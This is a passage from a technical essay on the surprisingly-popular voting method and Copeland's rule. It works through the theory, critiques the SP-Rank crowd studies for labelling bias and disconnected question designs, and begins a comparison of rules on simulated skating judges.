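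Every voter's prediction lies between the two possible vote shares, so nobody predicts more than 40 percent for *a*. As long as some voters have doubts, the average prediction is below 40 percent. In general, the correct answer's vote share is higher than the average prediction if it gets more votes when it is correct than it would get if it were wrong.

This is a weaker requirement than Copeland's. Copeland needs voters' accuracy to be above one half for the true order, while SP voting needs only the average of two accuracies to be above one half: voters' accuracy if *a* ranks above *b*, and their accuracy if *b* ranks above *a*. In the example these are 0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.55. If the second were 0.55 instead, the average would be 0.475, and *a* would get 40 percent of the votes if it ranked higher and 45 percent if it didn't. Voters would then predict more than 40 percent for *a*,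 so SP voting would wrongly choose *b* when *a* ranked higher.

Voters who interpret their evidence correctly and vote according to their beliefs always meet this requirement. Prelec and colleagues prove that the method then works with an unlimited crowd, as long as not everyone votes for the correct answer. They also prove that no method can reliably find the correct answer from votes and confidence alone, even if voters are perfectly rational. Their example compares the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

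| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before any evidence | 58% | 33% |
| Share voting "yes" if "yes" is correct | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting "yes" if "no" is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Actual share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting "yes" | 81% | 42% |

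The votes and the confidence ratings are the same for both questions, but the correct answers differ. Only the predictions tell the questions apart.

Real voters need not calculate so carefully, because the result stays the same if they predict the votes only for the answer they think more likely. If people who find the task too hard predict 50:50, the result moves towards that of ordinary majority voting. If both groups of voters in the example with *a* and *b* are equally likely to do this, the majority's wrong answer wins once more than 37 percent of voters predict 50:50.

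Dishonest predictions are a greater danger. If about 9 percent of the crowd voted for *b* but predicted that everyone else would vote for *a*, the average prediction for *a* would rise above 40 percent and *b* would win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people for accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers.

### More than two answers

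With three or more possible answers, several can get more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues therefore give each answer *k* a prediction-normalized score:

*V*(*k*) = *f*(*k*) × Σ_*j* *g*(*j* | *k*) / *g*(*k* | *j*).

Here *f*(*k*) is the share of voters who choose *k*, and *g*(*j* | *k*) is the average share that those voters predict for answer *j*. The sum includes *k* itself, which contributes 1. The answer with the highest score wins. In the example with two items, the scores are

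- *V*(*a* above *b*) = 0.4 × (1 + 0.653/0.336) = 1.18
- *V*(*b* above *a*) = 0.6 × (1 + 0.336/0.653) = 0.91

Hosseini and colleagues print 0.3 instead of 0.4 and 0.7 instead of 0.6 at one point in this calculation, but their final scores are correct.

The formula divides each answer's share of the votes by the share that voters would have expected before anyone saw a clue. By Bayes' rule, each ratio *g*(*j* | *k*)/*g*(*k* | *j*) equals the expected share for *j* divided by the expected share for *k*. The expected shares add up to 1, so the ratios add up to 1 divided by the expected share for *k*. Before the clues, voters would have expected *a* to get 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 34 percent of the votes and *b* to get the other 66 percent. The score for *a* is therefore 0.40/0.34, or 1.18, and the score for *b* is 0.60/0.66, or 0.91.

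By Bayes' rule again, the score of *k* also equals the belief that *k*'s voters have in the true answer, divided by everyone's belief in it before the clues. This is 0.471/0.4 = 1.18 for *a*'s voters and 0.364/0.4 = 0.91 for *b*'s voters. The highest score should therefore identify the truth, because it goes to the answer whose voters believe most strongly in the truth, although the organiser never learns what anyone believes.

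For this to work, the people who vote for an answer must think it more likely than the people who vote for any other answer do. They don't have to think it is the most likely answer. Hosseini and colleagues describe the condition as if voters had to, but their own example shows otherwise, because *a*'s voters think *b* is more likely.

Nor is it enough for everyone to vote for the answer they think most likely. Prelec and colleagues give a counterexample with three groups of voters:

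| Voters for | Belief in answer 1 | Belief in answer 2 | Belief in answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Answer 2 | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Answer 3 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

If answer 1 is correct, the voters for answer 2 have the most confidence in their answer, at 45 percent. The method therefore returns answer 2, no matter how many people vote.

Voters often share background knowledge, which a majority vote counts again with every voter. Predictions correct for this repeated counting. Prelec and colleagues found the problem when art professionals and students estimated the prices of artworks. Most artworks are cheap, so people tended to guess low. For a piece worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. SP voting in effect lowered the share of votes needed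 for a high price from 50 percent to about 25 percent.

If voters have no shared leaning, predictions may add nothing. In the *Partial Preferences* paper, Hosseini and colleagues prove a guarantee for SP voting, assuming that all rankings are equally likely beforehand. Under their mixture of Mallows models, every ranking then has the same expected share of votes. Each ranking's score is therefore the same multiple of its vote share, so SP voting returns the most common vote, as the modal ranking rule does. The guarantee is valuable, but it gives no evidence that adding predictions improves on using votes alone.

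### Turning predictions into a majority graph

Applying the score directly to rankings is impractical. Each voter would have to predict 24 percentages for four items and 120 for five. The organiser would also need far more voters than possible rankings to estimate all the vote shares. In *Concentric Rank-Order Models*, Hosseini and colleagues prove a bound on the number of voters that grows with *m*! for *m* items. They state that treating pairs separately can reduce this to about *m*² under additional assumptions.

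Their practical version therefore decides one pair at a time. In its most detailed format, each voter ranks the items and then gives the ranking they expect to be most common among other participants. The program reads off each voter's vote and prediction for every pair. It then uses two settings, α (above one half) and β (below one half), to convert each prediction into a share of votes for *a* above *b*:

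| Voter's own order | Predicted order | Share assigned to *a* above *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* above *b* | *a* above *b* | α |
| *a* above *b* | *b* above *a* | 1 − α |
| *b* above *a* | *a* above *b* | 1 − β |
| *b* above *a* | *b* above *a* | β |

The program averages these shares over all voters and ranks *a* above *b* if the actual share of votes for *a* is larger than the average. In the worked example, both groups expect most people to put *b* above *a*. With α = 0.65 and β = 0.4, the program assigns 0.35 to the voters for *a* and 0.4 to the voters for *b*. The average is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.38, which is below the actual share of 0.40, so *a* still wins.

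Repeating this for every pair produces a graph like the majority graph, but with some majorities reversed. This corrected graph can still contain cycles. Hosseini and colleagues choose as the top item the one that beats the most others, breaking ties at random, which is the Copeland rule applied to the corrected graph. If they collect complete rankings without predictions, the graph is the ordinary majority graph and the method is Copeland itself. Predictions therefore change how each pairwise contest is decided, but not how the wins are counted.

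The conversion is flawed because its result can depend on which item the program labels *a*. Suppose six of ten voters rank the United Kingdom above Vietnam by population, the other four rank Vietnam higher, and everyone expects their own order to be the most common. The *Partial Preferences* paper uses α = 0.55 and β = 0.1.

- If the United Kingdom is *a*, its predicted share is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37. Its actual share is 0.6, so the United Kingdom wins.
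- If Vietnam is *a*, its predicted share is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.28. Its actual share is 0.4, so Vietnam wins.

With these predictions and settings, the item labeled *a* wins whenever it has more than about 18 percent of the votes. The pseudocode does not specify which item is *a*. If the data file lists the items in their true order and the earlier item is always *a*, the method can look more accurate than it is, as can happen with Copeland's ties. Setting β to 1 − α removes the problem, because the program then assigns the same share to a predicted order whichever item comes first. Randomly choosing which item is *a* removes the systematic advantage but leaves some results to chance.

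### Joining short questions

For a long list, the organiser can ask each voter about a few items at a time. The *Partial Preferences* paper gives two ways to combine SP voting with a rule such as Copeland.

**Partial-SP** applies SP voting to each short question to get a corrected order of its items. Copeland then combines these short orders into a complete ranking, treating each one as a vote. Copeland uses only these orders, not the original votes, so the final ranking can benefit from the corrections but can also include any errors they introduce.

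**Aggregated-SP** applies Copeland earlier, to the original votes, to give each item a score. For each pair of items, it then puts their scores into the SP formula in place of their vote shares, and uses the voters' predictions as before. This weakens the logic of the method, because voters predicted the share of voters who prefer one item of the pair, while a Copeland score counts an item's wins against all the other items. The score also stays the same whether an item wins a contest with 51 percent of the vote or 99 percent.

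The paper's pseudocode for the final comparison mistakenly picks the order with the lower score. Anyone programming either method should instead pick the order with the higher score, as in the paper's explanation.

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of method. Hosseini and colleagues spaced the five items in each question six places apart in the true ranking of 36. One question contained items 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25, and another contained items 7, 13, 19, 25 and 31. They say that overlapping questions allow comparisons between items in different questions. But with this spacing, the questions split the items into six groups of six, and no chain of comparisons links one group to another.

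Suppose every comparison is correct. Items 1 to 6 each have four wins and no losses, items 7 to 12 each have four wins and one loss, and so on down the list. Sorting by wins minus losses puts these blocks of six in the right order but leaves a six-way tie inside each block. Breaking these ties at random puts an average of 45 of the 630 pairs in the wrong order, which gives a Kendall tau correlation of about 0.86. The blocks themselves are in the right order only because the researchers used the true ranking to spread each group evenly over the list. An organiser who doesn't know the true ranking can't do this, and should instead choose overlapping questions that connect all the items.

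### Tests on single questions

Prelec and colleagues tested SP voting on 490 yes-or-no judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which they also measured confidence, it made 36 percent fewer errors than majority voting and 24 percent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

SP voting cut errors by 48 percent on questions about state capitals, but by only 14 percent in the general knowledge study, the only one that recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In that study, the average prediction was between 40 and 60 percent for 81 percent of the questions. Such predictions rarely overturn a majority, because an answer still needs close to half the votes to win.

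Later tests asked people to predict events that had not yet happened. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, asked about the winners of 256 American football games. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, describe the results as mixed because, among participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, SP voting beat many media commentators but not a simple majority. Those figures need caution because Lee, Danileiko and Vi report in *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* that a coding error led them to use the wrong predictions and confidence ratings in some analyses of this group.

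Rutchick and colleagues then ran three preregistered studies. In the first two, they identified experts with a knowledge test. The participants in the basketball study came mainly from online forums about basketball and sports betting, and knew far more about the sport than students or Mechanical Turk workers did.

| Voters and events | Majority | Weighted by confidence | SP voting |
|---|---|---|---|
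| All students, 216 football games | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Tested experts, same games | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| All participants, 110 US election races | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Self-described experts, same races | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Tested experts, same races | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Basketball followers, 465 games | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

SP voting came first in all three groups with demonstrated knowledge, but its lead over the majority was only 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games (counting a tie as half). For the other groups, the results ranged from a negligible gain to a clear loss. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight beat SP voting in all three studies. Predictions about other voters can help recover knowledge that only a minority has, but not if no voter has it.

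Small studies are also likely to miss a real benefit. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal voters answering 50 questions in groups of 30. SP voting was more accurate than the majority, but the difference was statistically significant in only about 40 percent of the simulated studies.

A deeper problem is that a minority can be wrong and also know that it is a minority. Rutchick and colleagues illustrate the method by asking whether Reno, Nevada, is west of Los Angeles. Suppose 30 percent of people correctly say yes and predict that 15 percent will agree. The others expect only 10 percent to say yes. The average prediction is 11.5 percent, which is below the actual 30 percent, so "yes" is surprisingly popular.

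In a 2017 comment, reposted under the blog post *Surprising Popularity*, a reader asked what would happen with the question "Does homeopathy cure cancer?" Suppose 10 percent of a crowd say yes and correctly predict that 10 percent will, while everyone else predicts 3 percent. SP voting then selects "yes", because the actual share of 10 percent exceeds the average prediction of 3.7 percent. This can't happen with the ideal voters in the theorem, because they all agree on how likely each clue is under each possible answer. People who disagree about what counts as evidence break that assumption, and their answers look just like those of an informed minority.

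### Weighting voters by accuracy

An organiser who knows how accurate each voter is can avoid predictions altogether. Suppose voters err independently and both orders of a pair are equally likely beforehand. A vote from someone with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds in favour of that voter's order by *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best decision is to give each voter the weight

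*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and choose the order with the larger total.

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.41 |

A voter with an accuracy of 0.9 outweighs five voters with an accuracy of 0.6, but not six. A voter who guesses at random has no influence. A voter with an accuracy of 0.4 counts against the order they choose, because they are wrong more often than right.

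In the opening example with five voters, three wrongly ranked the United Kingdom above Vietnam. Suppose the first voter, who made no mistakes, has an accuracy of 0.9 and the others 0.6. The two votes for Vietnam then have a total weight of 2.60, against 1.22 for the United Kingdom, so Vietnam wins with odds of 4 to 1. The other pairs were already correct and remain so. Copeland counts wins in this weighted majority graph as usual and returns the true ranking.

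Weights can make a crowd reliable when no number of unweighted votes would. In the earlier example, 10 percent of voters had an accuracy of 0.9 and the rest 0.4. With the correct weights, 70 such voters are enough to order four items with at most a 5 percent risk of error, but the organiser must know that most voters do worse than chance.

The organiser can estimate each voter's accuracy by asking them to compare pairs whose correct order is known. The estimate is noisy if there are only a few pairs. A voter with a true accuracy of 0.6 has a 13 percent chance of getting fewer than half of 20 independent pairs right, and would then receive a negative weight. A voter who gets all 20 right would receive an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each voter's record keeps the weights finite, and gives this voter a weight of 3.04.

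### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate error rates without known answers in 1979, and much later work on crowdsourcing builds on it. A simple version for pairs has four steps:

1. Take the majority order of each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each voter's accuracy by how often they agree with these answers.
3. Recalculate the answers, weighting voters by their estimated accuracy.
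4. Repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

The full method works with probabilities instead of fixed provisional answers, and can estimate a separate error rate for each type of answer.

How often voters agree can reveal how accurate each of them is. Suppose three independent voters judge a very large number of pairs. The first and second agree on 74 percent of them, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. Two voters with accuracies *p* and *q* agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fit all three figures exactly.

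But accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 fit them equally well, because replacing *p* with 1 − *p* and *q* with 1 − *q* only swaps the two terms in the formula. If we make this replacement for every voter and also reverse every supposed true answer, the complete set of votes is exactly as probable as before, so we can't tell which solution is right by collecting more votes.

Without known answers, the method has to assume that most voters beat chance, which it does by starting from the majority. This assumption is false for the crowd in which 10 percent of voters have an accuracy of 0.9 and the rest 0.4. The method will estimate these accuracies as 0.1 and 0.6, one minus the true values. It will then give the informed voters a weight of −2.20 and put every pair in the wrong order.

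Errors that voters share on only some pairs can also mislead it. Suppose 20 percent of a large crowd have an accuracy of 0.9 on every pair. The other 80 percent have an accuracy of 0.7 on four fifths of the pairs and 0.2 on the remaining fifth, for an average of 0.6. Most voters beat chance overall, but the majority is wrong on that fifth of the pairs.

Informed voters agree with these majorities on 74 percent of the pairs, and the others on 72 percent. These estimates of accuracy count agreement with wrong answers, so the two groups receive almost equal weights, 1.05 and 0.94. Recalculating the answers with these weights changes none of them, so the method stops without correcting any wrong majority. If the organiser instead measures accuracy on a representative set of pairs with known answers, the weights are 2.20 and 0.41. The informed voters then outweigh the others, and a large crowd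 gets every pair right.

### What the extra information costs

These methods need different amounts of work from voters and organisers.

| Method | Extra work for each voter | Known answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| SP voting over all rankings of four items | 24 percentages per question | none |
| SP voting by pairs, with percentages | 6 percentages per question | none |
| SP voting by pairs, with a predicted ranking | one ranking per question | some, to choose α and β |
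| Weights from check questions | answers to the check questions | one for every check pair |
| Weights from agreement | votes on many pairs that others also judge | none if most voters beat chance |

Asking for a predicted ranking saves voters a lot of work, but the organiser then has to choose α and β. In the study with the four countries, Hosseini and colleagues set aside 15 of their 60 questions to choose these values and tried 289 combinations for each question format. Their version of SP voting therefore needs some questions with known answers, as well as votes and predictions. An organiser without known answers would have to use values chosen for another crowd, which may not suit the new one.

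In the same study, participants also spent longer on both the tutorial and the questions as the prediction task became more detailed. On average, they rated the formats as similarly difficult, but individual participants tended to rate formats that asked for complete rankings as harder than those that asked only for a top choice. In the *Partial Preferences* study, the only format that took significantly longer per question asked participants to pick three items and then predict a complete ranking.

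Prelec and colleagues designed SP voting to work on a single question, whereas weights based on accuracy need a record of each voter's answers to other questions. For a one-off question put to strangers, asking for predictions may therefore be the only practical remedy. If the same people will judge hundreds of similar pairs, one set of check questions can supply the weights for every pair, as long as each voter's accuracy stays roughly the same.

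## Crowd experiments with Copeland as the baseline

In theory, prediction reports can correct a wrong majority. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on two crowds from Amazon Mechanical Turk, comparing SP voting with Copeland and other vote-only rules. SP voting did better in nearly every comparison, often by a wide margin. The size of that margin is less certain, because the choice of questions strongly affected some reported figures and the order of items in the data files may have too.

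### Sixty questions with four items

Hosseini and colleagues first published the study with the four countries in 2021. In the longer journal version of August 2026, 720 participants answered 60 questions, 20 each on the populations of countries, the box-office earnings of films and the auction prices of paintings. Each question had four items, spaced six places apart in the true ranking of the top 50.

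The study used six answer formats. Participants voted with either their top choice or a full ranking, and then predicted the most common top choice, predicted a ranking, or made no prediction. Twenty people answered each question in each format, for a total of 7,200 answers.

Individual participants did no better than chance. The average vote had about three of its six pairs in the wrong order, and participants named the wrong top item about three quarters of the time. When participants gave full rankings as both votes and predictions, SP voting came closer to the true ranking in all three domains than any of the six vote-only rules (Copeland, Borda, maximin, plurality, plurality with a runoff, and instant-runoff voting).

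The vote-only rules combined the votes from all three formats that asked for a full ranking, so they had 60 votes per question, while SP voting had 20. This is a considerable advantage if voters err independently. If each voter orders a pair correctly with probability 0.55, a majority of 20 voters is right about 67 percent of the time (counting ties as half) and a majority of 60 about 78 percent. The extra votes don't help if most voters make the same error.

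Two other choices favoured SP voting. Hosseini and colleagues used 15 of the 60 questions to choose SP voting's two settings, α and β, but according to a footnote, the reported errors are averages over all 60. A quarter of the score therefore seems to come from questions used to choose the settings.

They also measured the accuracy of SP voting on its pairwise decisions without first turning them into a ranking, which helps when the decisions form a cycle. In the earlier example with nine votes, the majority graph has one wrong pair, while Copeland with random tie-breaking averages 1.5 wrong pairs.

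One comparison within the study uses the same scoring and number of votes throughout. Hosseini and colleagues ran the same program on 20 votes per question from people who ranked the items without making predictions, in which case it returns the ordinary majority graph. Average error was lower when participants also predicted the top choice, and lower still when they predicted a ranking. This is the study's best evidence that predictions help, although the formats with predictions still benefited from the fitted settings.

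When the goal was to find only the top item, SP voting beat all six rules for countries and films but not for paintings. The exception may be due to chance. With 20 questions per domain, the error rate of a method that is right half the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

Participants who named their top choice and predicted other people's ranking provided better data for SP voting than those who ranked the items themselves and predicted only other people's top choice. The two formats took about the same time, so an organiser who can ask for only one ranking should ask for the predicted one.

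### Thirty-six items, five at a time

Few organisers can ask people to rank a long list at once. In the *Partial Preferences* study, Hosseini and colleagues therefore split the 36 items in each domain into 12 overlapping questions of five items each. The 432 participants used nine answer formats, and 16 people answered each question in each format. The researchers estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the participants were experts.

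Both methods for long lists recovered the full ranking better than Copeland, which used only the votes. Partial-SP, which corrects the answers to each short question before combining them, clearly beat Aggregated-SP, which combines the votes first. Partial-SP worked about as well when participants picked two of the five items, in no particular order, and predicted which two other people would pick. This is much less work than ranking all five items twice.

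Aggregated-SP beat Copeland, Borda and maximin, but Schulze matched it using only the votes. If Copeland had been the only baseline, the improvement would have seemed to come from the predictions.

### A simulation with 1 percent experts

Real crowds are too small to show what happens as the number of voters grows, so *Concentric Rank-Order Models* (Hosseini et al., 2025) simulated 500 votes, about five of them from experts.

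Copeland improved as the number of votes grew, though more slowly than SP voting. Five experts can't account for this improvement, so the intermediates and non-experts must also have leaned towards the truth. SP voting's results also varied less, and it did better than Copeland in a small test with 48 real answers.

The simulated advantage depends on how the simulated voters make predictions. SP voting picks the order that is more common than predicted, so predictions can help only if they lean less towards the truth than the votes do. Suppose that 60 percent of votes and, independently, 60 percent of predictions put a pair in its true order. With α = 0.65 and β = 0.35, the average predicted share for the true order is 0.53. The actual share of 0.60 is 0.07 above this prediction but 0.10 above the half needed for a majority, so SP voting would need more than twice as many voters as Copeland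 to be equally reliable. The simulation shows that SP voting can need fewer voters than Copeland when the crowd's predictions are less accurate than its votes, but not that expert minorities in general give it this advantage.

### The SP-Rank benchmark

In January 2026, Hosseini and colleagues released SP-Rank, a public dataset of 12,384 answers from 1,152 participants. These totals equal those of the two crowd studies combined (7,200 plus 5,184 answers, and 720 plus 432 participants), so SP-Rank appears to be a new analysis of the same answers, not a third experiment. Its results can't count as an independent replication, but they are given as exact numbers, while the earlier papers show theirs mainly in charts.

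The table shows how well each method recovered the full list, measured by Kendall tau correlation and averaged over the three domains. The SP column shows the result of correcting each question with SP voting and then applying the named rule.

| Data | Rule | Votes alone | With SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-item questions, 50 items in total | Borda | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| | Copeland | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| | Maximin | 0.40 | 0.62 |
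| Five-item questions, 36 items in total | Borda | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| | Copeland | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| | Maximin | 0.41 | 0.92 |

Participants ranked the items in the four-item questions and picked three items in the five-item questions. In both, they also predicted a ranking. Copeland's rise from 0.08 to 0.85 means the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 54 to 92.5 percent.

Hosseini and colleagues write that SP voting consistently outperforms the vote-only rules in every format, but their results include exceptions. When participants gave and predicted only a top choice, adding SP voting to maximin lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.38 for four-item questions and from 0.40 to 0.38 for five-item questions.

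SP-Rank also reports accuracy within each question, before the program joins the questions into a long list. The figures below are averages over the three rules for the four-item questions with full rankings.

| Domain | Votes alone | With SP |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Films | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Paintings | −0.10 | 0.56 |

The votes on countries contain useful information. A correlation of 0.35 means that the combined votes ordered about two thirds of the pairs correctly, too many to be luck. With only 20 voters per question, some of the remaining errors are probably noise that more votes would remove. Others could come from shared misconceptions about particular countries.

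For paintings, the combined votes got only 45 percent of pairs right, a correlation of −0.10. Either a shared error or guessing could cause this. The average correlation of random rankings over 20 questions would have a standard error of 0.11, so −0.10 is not clearly different from zero. In the five-item questions, the correlations for paintings ranged from −0.11 to 0.09, depending on the format. The crowd as a whole seems to have had almost no usable knowledge of auction prices, so collecting more votes of the same kind would probably waste money.

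These correlations don't show whether people guessed or held strong beliefs that were wrong about as often as right. The size of the majorities could help distinguish the two. If 20 people guess, the painting with more votes in a pair gets about 12 on average. Much larger majorities would mean that participants shared beliefs about which paintings were expensive, even though those beliefs were no better than chance overall.

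### How the choice of questions limits accuracy

The full-list results also depend on which items appeared together. Each five-item question contained items six places apart in the true ranking. Hosseini and colleagues chose this spacing partly so that small changes in the data, such as new population figures, would not change the correct answers. But the spacing also splits the 36 items into six groups, and no question compares items from different groups.

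Each group has two questions, one without its top item and one without its bottom item. The top and bottom items therefore never appear in the same question, which leaves 14 compared pairs per group. Altogether, participants compared only 84 of the 630 pairs.

The following table shows the scores each item would get from the formulas printed in Hosseini and colleagues' SP-Rank paper if SP voting corrected every question perfectly. The maximin scores are calculated as if the program skips missing pairs.

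| True ranks | Copeland | Borda | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | +4 | +4 | 1 |
| 7–12 | +3 | +6 | 0 |
| 13–18 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| 19–24 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 25–30 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| 31–36 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| **Expected correlation** | **0.86** | **0.63** | **0.29** |
| **Highest reported correlation** | **0.85** | **0.70** | **0.92** |

Copeland's figure, calculated earlier, is 0.857 before rounding. The rule puts the six blocks in the right order but leaves the items within each block tied.

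With perfect answers, no rule that treats all items alike can do better on average. The six groups produce identical results, so swapping two whole groups leaves the data unchanged. A rule that uses only the data is therefore equally likely to put item 1 above or below item 2.

Borda does worse because it adds up points regardless of how often an item appeared. Items 7 to 12 earn more points than items 1 to 6 because they appear in two questions instead of one. The reverse happens at the bottom of the list. Averaging each item's points over its appearances would correct both mistakes and raise Borda to 0.857 as well.

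Maximin scores an item by its worst result, and every item below the first block scores zero in at least one comparison, so the printed formula leaves 30 items tied at zero. The paper doesn't say whether the program skips missing pairs. If it counts them as zero instead, all 36 items tie and the expected correlation is 0.

The 0.92 reported for maximin is therefore far above what its printed formula can be expected to achieve, and above the limit for any rule that treats items alike. Lucky tie-breaking does not plausibly explain the result, because even if all the blocks were in the right order, the chance of averaging 0.92 over three domains would be less than one in 100,000.

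One possible explanation is that the program did not break ties at random, although the printed algorithm requires it. If the data file listed the items by true rank and the program left tied items in that order, maximin would appear to return a perfect ranking. This would also help explain maximin's results on votes alone, without predictions. Its correlation was never above 0.13 within the questions, but it was between 0.36 and 0.42 on the full lists in every format, where Borda and Copeland reached at most 0.15. A constant bonus from ties would produce this pattern, but so might an undocumented change to the formula.

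Borda's 0.70 is also higher than its printed formula gives with perfect answers, and mistakes would normally lower that figure. Copeland's 0.85 is below the limit, but surprisingly close to it. The corrected orders behind it had an average correlation of 0.88 with the truth, so about seven of the 120 pairs within the questions were wrong in each domain. If a single question swaps items 1 and 7, Copeland puts 11 more pairs of the full list in the wrong order and the expected correlation falls to 0.82. Some mistakes in the middle of a group add only half a wrong pair on average, so 0.85 is possible if most of the errors were like this.

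These figures therefore can't show that maximin is better than Copeland, or that Copeland is better than Borda. With perfect answers, the missing pairs alone would make the three printed formulas give very different results, and the order of those results would not match the reported one.

The 50-item list has the same problem because its questions also use a spacing of six, which splits the list into six unconnected groups of eight or nine items. The first study reports 20 questions per domain, but SP-Rank reports 10. Ten questions with four items each would cover at most 40 of the 50 items, leaving at least ten with no votes.

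An organiser who doesn't know the true ranking can't space the items this evenly. Suppose they split 36 items at random into six groups of six, get every comparison within each group right, and rank the items by number of wins. The expected correlation is only about 0.68, because the third-best item in one group may be better than the best item in another. Even spacing alone, with no change in voting rule, raises this to 0.857.

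### How much the predictions add

The results within each question don't depend on how the program joins the questions, so the missing pairs can't explain them. In the five-item questions with full rankings, Copeland's correlation was 0.03 on votes alone and 0.85 with SP voting. SP voting cut the share of wrong pairs from 48.5 percent to 7.5 percent, an 85 percent reduction. When Prelec and colleagues tested the original method on yes-or-no questions, it made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction here is four times as large, and the crowd's combined votes were barely better than chance, so the result needs a closer look.

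A possible cause is the labelling problem described earlier, in which the result for a pair can depend on which item the program calls *a*. *Partial Preferences* used α = 0.55 and β = 0.1, which give item *a* an advantage if participants tend to predict that others will agree with them. The paper's formula for choosing the questions lists the items in their true order. If the program used the same order, item *a* would always be the correct winner.

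This could produce a high correlation from votes that contain no information. Suppose that 16 participants each toss a coin to order a pair and that four out of five predict their own order. If *a* is always the correct item, SP voting with these settings gets the pair right 83.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.67. If nine out of ten predict their own order, the correlation is about 0.87, slightly higher than the reported 0.85.

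The labelling effect would also make detailed predictions look especially valuable. When participants predict only a top choice, six of the ten pairs in a five-item question don't include that choice. The program gives the prediction a neutral value of one half for those pairs, which reduces item *a*'s advantage. In the five-item questions, the correlation with SP voting was 0.57 when participants named a top choice and predicted a ranking, but 0.40 when they ranked the items and predicted a top choice. Useful information in the predictions could explain this difference, but so could labels that favour the correct item.

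The first study could have the same problem. Its program chose α and β by trying values and keeping those with the smallest error. If *a* was always the correct item, settings that favour *a* would have had an advantage in this search.

There is some evidence against this explanation. Hosseini and colleagues report from a search over their data that any α above one half and any β below one half would work. That range includes settings, such as α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, for which the labels make no difference. If SP voting is just as accurate with those settings, the labels can't be responsible. But the paper reports detailed results only for α = 0.55 and β = 0.1.

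The SP-Rank paper leaves it unclear whether the problem affects the benchmark. The algorithm Hosseini and colleagues print there doesn't use α or β. It scores every possible order of the items in a question, using the shares of people who voted for that order and who predicted it. But five items have 120 possible orders, and only 16 people answered each question in each format, so at least 104 orders would have no votes and the formula would repeatedly divide by zero. The benchmark may therefore have used the earlier pairwise program.

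Predictions probably helped somewhat, since the original method also improved on the majority in tests that didn't use these settings. But the published results don't establish that predictions can turn nearly random votes into an almost perfect ranking. A simple test would be to rerun the analysis with the labels of each pair swapped, which should leave the accuracy unchanged if the labels don't matter.

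The predictions offer another check. If the votes on a pair are evenly split and the labels make no difference, SP voting finds the true order only if the predictions lean towards the wrong one. For it to get more than 90 percent of such pairs right, participants would need to have predicted the wrong order much more often than they voted for it. The public dataset includes both votes and predictions, so anyone can count how often this happened.

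## Copeland against other rules in simulations, puzzles and rankings of AI systems

The studies of SP voting used Copeland mainly as a baseline to beat. Other studies have compared vote-only rules with one another, which gives a better idea of how strong a baseline Copeland is. Several of these comparisons leave Copeland out or don't report its results separately, so some of the evidence has to come from rules that behave like it.

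### Simulated figure skating judges

In *Statistical Comparison of Aggregation Rules for Votes*, Truchon and Gordon (2007) simulated panels of three or nine judges who ranked between 3 and 20 skaters with a known true order. They compared Borda, Kemeny and two rules that the International Skating Union had used. The union's 1998 rule, in force at the 2002 Winter Olympics, is Copeland with ties broken by Borda score. It counts a tied pair as a win for both skaters, as Llull did, but no pair can tie when the number of judges is odd. The union's older rule mainly uses each skater's median rank.

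The simulated judges vote as in the Mallows model, except that the biased coin can be more accurate for skaters who are further apart. For two skaters *d* places apart, the odds of a correct toss are e^(α + β(*d* − 1)) to 1. If β is 0, every pair has the same odds, which gives the Mallows model.

The table shows the results for nine judges. Error is the number of wrongly ordered pairs, with a tie counting as half.

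| Coin accuracy for neighbours | Two places apart | Skaters | Rules, from fewest errors to most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 88% | 3–10 and 12 | Borda, median rank, Copeland, Kemeny |
| 73% | 79% | 3–8 | Copeland, Kemeny, median rank, Borda |
| 75% | 75% | 3–6 | Copeland, Kemeny, median rank, Borda |
| 90% | 90% | 3–6 | Copeland and Kemeny level, median rank, Borda |

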